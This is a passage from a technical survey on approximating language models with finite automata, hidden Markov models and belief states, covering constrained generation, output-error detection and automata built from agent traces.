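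The restrictions give many symbols a probability of zero, which causes a problem for ordinary query learning. Suppose GPT-2 is allowed to generate only zeros and ones, and the grammar forbids adjacent zeros. The prefixes 0 and 10 should share a state. But GPT-2 can process the forbidden strings 00 and 100, and its predictions after them may differ. If they do, a learner that compares those predictions would assign 0 and 10 to different states because of strings that the restricted model never generates.

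Carrasco and colleagues therefore change the test for when two prefixes may share a state. Either both prefixes must be impossible, or both must be possible and have equivalent next-symbol distributions after every continuation that both allow. Distributions that allow different symbols are never equivalent. In the experiments with numbers described below, distributions that allow the same symbols are equivalent if their probabilities fall into the same intervals on a fixed scale. Fixed intervals avoid the grouping choices that Weiss and colleagues' tolerance requires.

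Their algorithm, Omit-Zero, also avoids queries about impossible strings. It was about 24 times as fast as the standard algorithm on random PDFAs with about 1,000 states and ten symbols, most of which had probability zero.

One test on GPT-2 looked for gender bias. The grammar allowed ten fields of study after "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", and the sampling rule kept the two most likely:

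| Beginning of the sentence | Tokenizer adds a space | Tokenizer adds no space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

Changing the tokenizer setting changed the most likely field, but replacing "man" with "woman" did not. The tokenizer setting matters possibly because the probability of a word split into several tokens is the product of several probabilities, which puts long words at a disadvantage. The PDFA makes the differences between the two sentences easy to see, but those differences describe GPT-2 under only one tokenizer setting.

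The other test measured fidelity. Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 write numbers between 0 and 1 using only the ten digits, and spent 30 seconds learning a PDFA. They then drew 10,000 numbers from GPT-2 and 10,000 from the PDFA, and found no significant difference in the numbers' values or lengths (p-values from 0.49 to 0.99). When they let GPT-2 use all 994 of its numeric tokens, they allowed 300 seconds for learning. The values still did not differ significantly when the researchers divided the range into ten intervals (p = 0.76), but they did with 20 intervals, and the lengths differed too. So fidelity was already worse at 994 symbols, about a fiftieth of GPT-2's full vocabulary. Bhattamishra and colleagues, who extracted DFAs from larger models, also limited the output to a few symbols.

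### Hidden Markov models that steer text

Other researchers replace the whole language model with a much smaller machine, but use it to control text. They choose a hidden Markov model whose states emit tokens. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a method called Ctrl-G, which has three steps:

1. Sample texts from the language model and train a hidden Markov model to give them similar probabilities.
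2. Write the requirement as a DFA, for example one that accepts every text containing "gets cold".
3. At each step, multiply the language model's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance that the finished text will meet the requirement. Rescale the products and sample the next token.

Blocking illegal tokens would not be enough here, because "gets cold" can still come later after almost any next token. Suppose the language model gives "milk" a probability of 0.6 and "soup" 0.4, and the estimated chance that "gets cold" will follow is 0.02 after "milk" and 0.12 after "soup". Multiplying gives 0.012 and 0.048, which rescale to probabilities of 0.2 for "milk" and 0.8 for "soup". Calculating the chance of "gets cold" exactly with the language model would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. With a hidden Markov model and a DFA,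 an algorithm only has to keep one number per pair of states.

Some requirements need very large DFAs. A DFA needs 32 states to accept the strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1, and this number doubles with each further position. A nondeterministic finite automaton, or NFA, may have several next states for the same symbol and accepts a string if any of its paths ends in an accepting state. An NFA needs only six states for the same language, because at each 1 it can start a separate path that checks whether exactly four more symbols follow. But an NFA can have several accepting paths for one string, so counting paths can count that string more than once. Counting the distinct accepted strings exactly is very hard in general.

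Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, approximate the count by sampling. They trained hidden Markov models with 128 states on text from Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, then tested 500 requirements on sentences of up to 64 tokens. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-E2B and, for comparison, for the proprietary GPT-5.6 Luna with a prompt alone:

| Method | Requirement met | Average time | Quality, from 1 to 4 |
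|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt only | 61.2% | 1.9 seconds | 2.93 |
| Gemma, prompt only | 45.4% | 1.0 seconds | 2.70 |
| Gemma, illegal tokens blocked | 100% | 2.5 seconds | 1.84 |
| Gemma, Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 seconds | 2.71 |
| Gemma, method of Sun and Meel | 100% | 28.5 seconds | 2.48 |

GPT-5.6 Luna graded the quality, and only texts that met their requirement counted, so the methods that succeeded less often were scored on different and probably easier cases. The comparison between the two methods that always succeeded is fairer. When a word had to appear on both sides of "and", blocking illegal tokens produced a sentence, dozens of repetitions of "end", and then the missing word, while Sun and Meel's method produced an ordinary sentence.

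These results don't show that 128 states describe Gemma, because the language model still supplies the next-token probabilities and the hidden Markov model only adjusts them. Even a crude approximation can therefore help. Sun and Meel prove an error bound relative to the hidden Markov model, but they point out that it doesn't cover how far that model differs from the language model. The states are also hard to interpret. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 128 states have 6.4 million emission probabilities, and nothing in the training gives a state a meaning that people would recognise.

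*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses the same technique to guide a language model during reinforcement learning. It trains the hidden Markov model once, on the language model before reinforcement learning, and reuses it throughout. The hidden Markov model is therefore not meant to stay faithful to the language model as it changes.

### Abstract states that flag bad outputs

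*LUNA* (2023) groups hidden states, as earlier methods did, to detect untrustworthy outputs. Llama-7b has 131,072 hidden-state values per token, with 4,096 in each of its 32 layers. LUNA first compresses these vectors to fewer dimensions, then divides them into groups with a grid or a clustering algorithm. The groups become the states of a Markov chain, whose transition probabilities come from recorded outputs. LUNA can fit a hidden Markov model instead.

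A detector of this kind can be useful without high fidelity, as long as bad outputs tend to pass through different states from good ones. But it only flags errors and does not explain them. The states also depend on the compression and the number of groups, so Kolen's objection applies here too.

### A distribution over states

All machines that move from one definite state to another may be the wrong description of a language model. Suppose a process has hidden states and its symbols reveal them only partly. The best a reader can do is keep a probability for each state, which researchers call a belief state, and update it after every symbol. If η is the row vector of these probabilities and T(x) contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

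η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. This is the WFA update with a rescaling step.

Take the earlier generator with two coins, A giving a 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, but let it run without stopping and switch coins with probability 0.1 after each toss. The matrix for the symbol 1 is

T(1) = [[0.72, 0.08], [0.02, 0.18]].

The entry 0.72, for example, is the probability 0.8 that coin A gives a 1, times the probability 0.9 that the generator keeps coin A. The belief starts at (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying it by T(1) gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26). A second 1 would raise the probability of coin A from 0.74 to 0.835, while a 0 would lower it to 0.433. New strings keep producing new beliefs, so a PDFA can only approximate them. If the symbols always reveal the state, all the probability lies on one state and the belief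 behaves like the state of an ordinary automaton.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but collapsed when they shuffled the beliefs.

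A second process produced two random bits followed by a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. The transformer's last layer did not contain the full pattern of beliefs, but all layers together did. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than those between the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). This confirms that a transformer's final vector can lose information that later predictions need. The 36 belief states and their fixed transitions also form a finite automaton, so the two descriptions can coincide.

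Beliefs could also explain why the clusters in X's experiment matched the true states poorly when the symbols revealed little. The activations would then be spread between the states instead of clustered around them.

### Beliefs in pretrained models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models not trained on these processes. They prompted Qwen3.5-9B and 4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-E2B with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols. After that, a linear map from the best layer's activations recovered the beliefs with R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

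Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief. In the last third of the layers of Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted the model's predictions to match the new belief, about as accurately as the unmodified model predicts from the real sequence. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But a belief also determines the next-symbol probabilities, so the intervention may have worked by changing only those. They leave open whether the other information in the belief affects later predictions. They had also selected processes that the models could predict well.

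In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion. They compared 12 open models with known prediction algorithms and examined the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B in detail. They could decode the correct beliefs from these activations too, and changing the beliefs in later layers shifted the predictions. But computing the correct beliefs requires knowledge of the process, which a model has to infer from the prompt. Among the methods a model could use for this, the researchers could best control the predictions by changing the internal values of one that uses only the last few symbols. In OLMo-2-1B, they could decode the beliefs well but could not steer the predictions, even by replacing the entire activation at one position.

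The two accounts are hard to separate because recent symbols often nearly determine the belief. In the example with two coins, the probability of coin A after four ones in a row is between 0.857 and 0.872, whatever came before them. Balcells and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B typically matched that of a predictor using the last three to five symbols, although for one process the matching predictor used eleven. For a fixed process with two symbols, a predictor that uses the last four is a PDFA with 16 states. A finite machine may therefore describe the model's behaviour in this narrow setting quite well, even if the model's activations vary continuously.

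### Machines for narrow tasks

Users often care about one task, format or kind of dialogue. A small automaton extracted for that case may be informative, even though one for the whole model would be unreadable. The objection is that the small automaton describes the model only under the prompts and settings used to extract it, and adding a single sentence to a prompt can change how a language model behaves.

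*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2026) defines two inputs as equivalent if the model behaves the same way on both for a chosen task and set of contexts. In the paper's experiments, models learned a rule about remainders and often applied it to a group of cases they had not seen. When the models later learned that this group was an exception, their answers to other cases changed too, even though training had repeated the earlier examples. This would follow if the model used one internal state for all of these cases, but Park and Choi have not identified such a state.

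Other studies build machines from the recorded actions of agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each step to a label such as "search" or "edit" and create one state per label, plus a start state. The resulting machines have 7 to 43 states across twelve datasets. Features computed from the states predict failed runs with a score of up to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

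These machines are small because each state records only the agent's last action. An agent searching for the second time is in the same state as one searching for the first, even if it behaves differently. Cho and colleagues also found that one machine, built from the customer-service dialogues of four language models, could replay the dialogues of each. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape behaviour more than the choice of model. But merging states never removes a recorded path, so a machine built from all four models' dialogues should replay nearly all of them however much the models differ. Building a machine from one model's dialogues and testing it on those of the other three would provide better evidence.

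*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) builds Markov chains that can have several states for the same action if the agent behaves differently afterwards. The team recorded 20 runs on each of 12 tasks by a security-testing agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The same language model sorted the actions and results into categories, and a state-merging algorithm turned the sequences into Markov chains. In one task, the chain showed that the agent finished immediately after finding what it needed in only 30% of cases and otherwise took unnecessary steps. Hints derived from the chains also affected a smaller model, ministral-8b, which succeeded in 3 of 60 runs without them. It succeeded in 17 with the best of four methods, but in only one with another.

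The hints show that the chains contain useful information about the tasks, but not how faithfully the chains describe the agent. The probabilities are rough because there are only 20 runs per task. The states also depend on the categories that the language model chose, and if it puts two different actions in one category, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish them.
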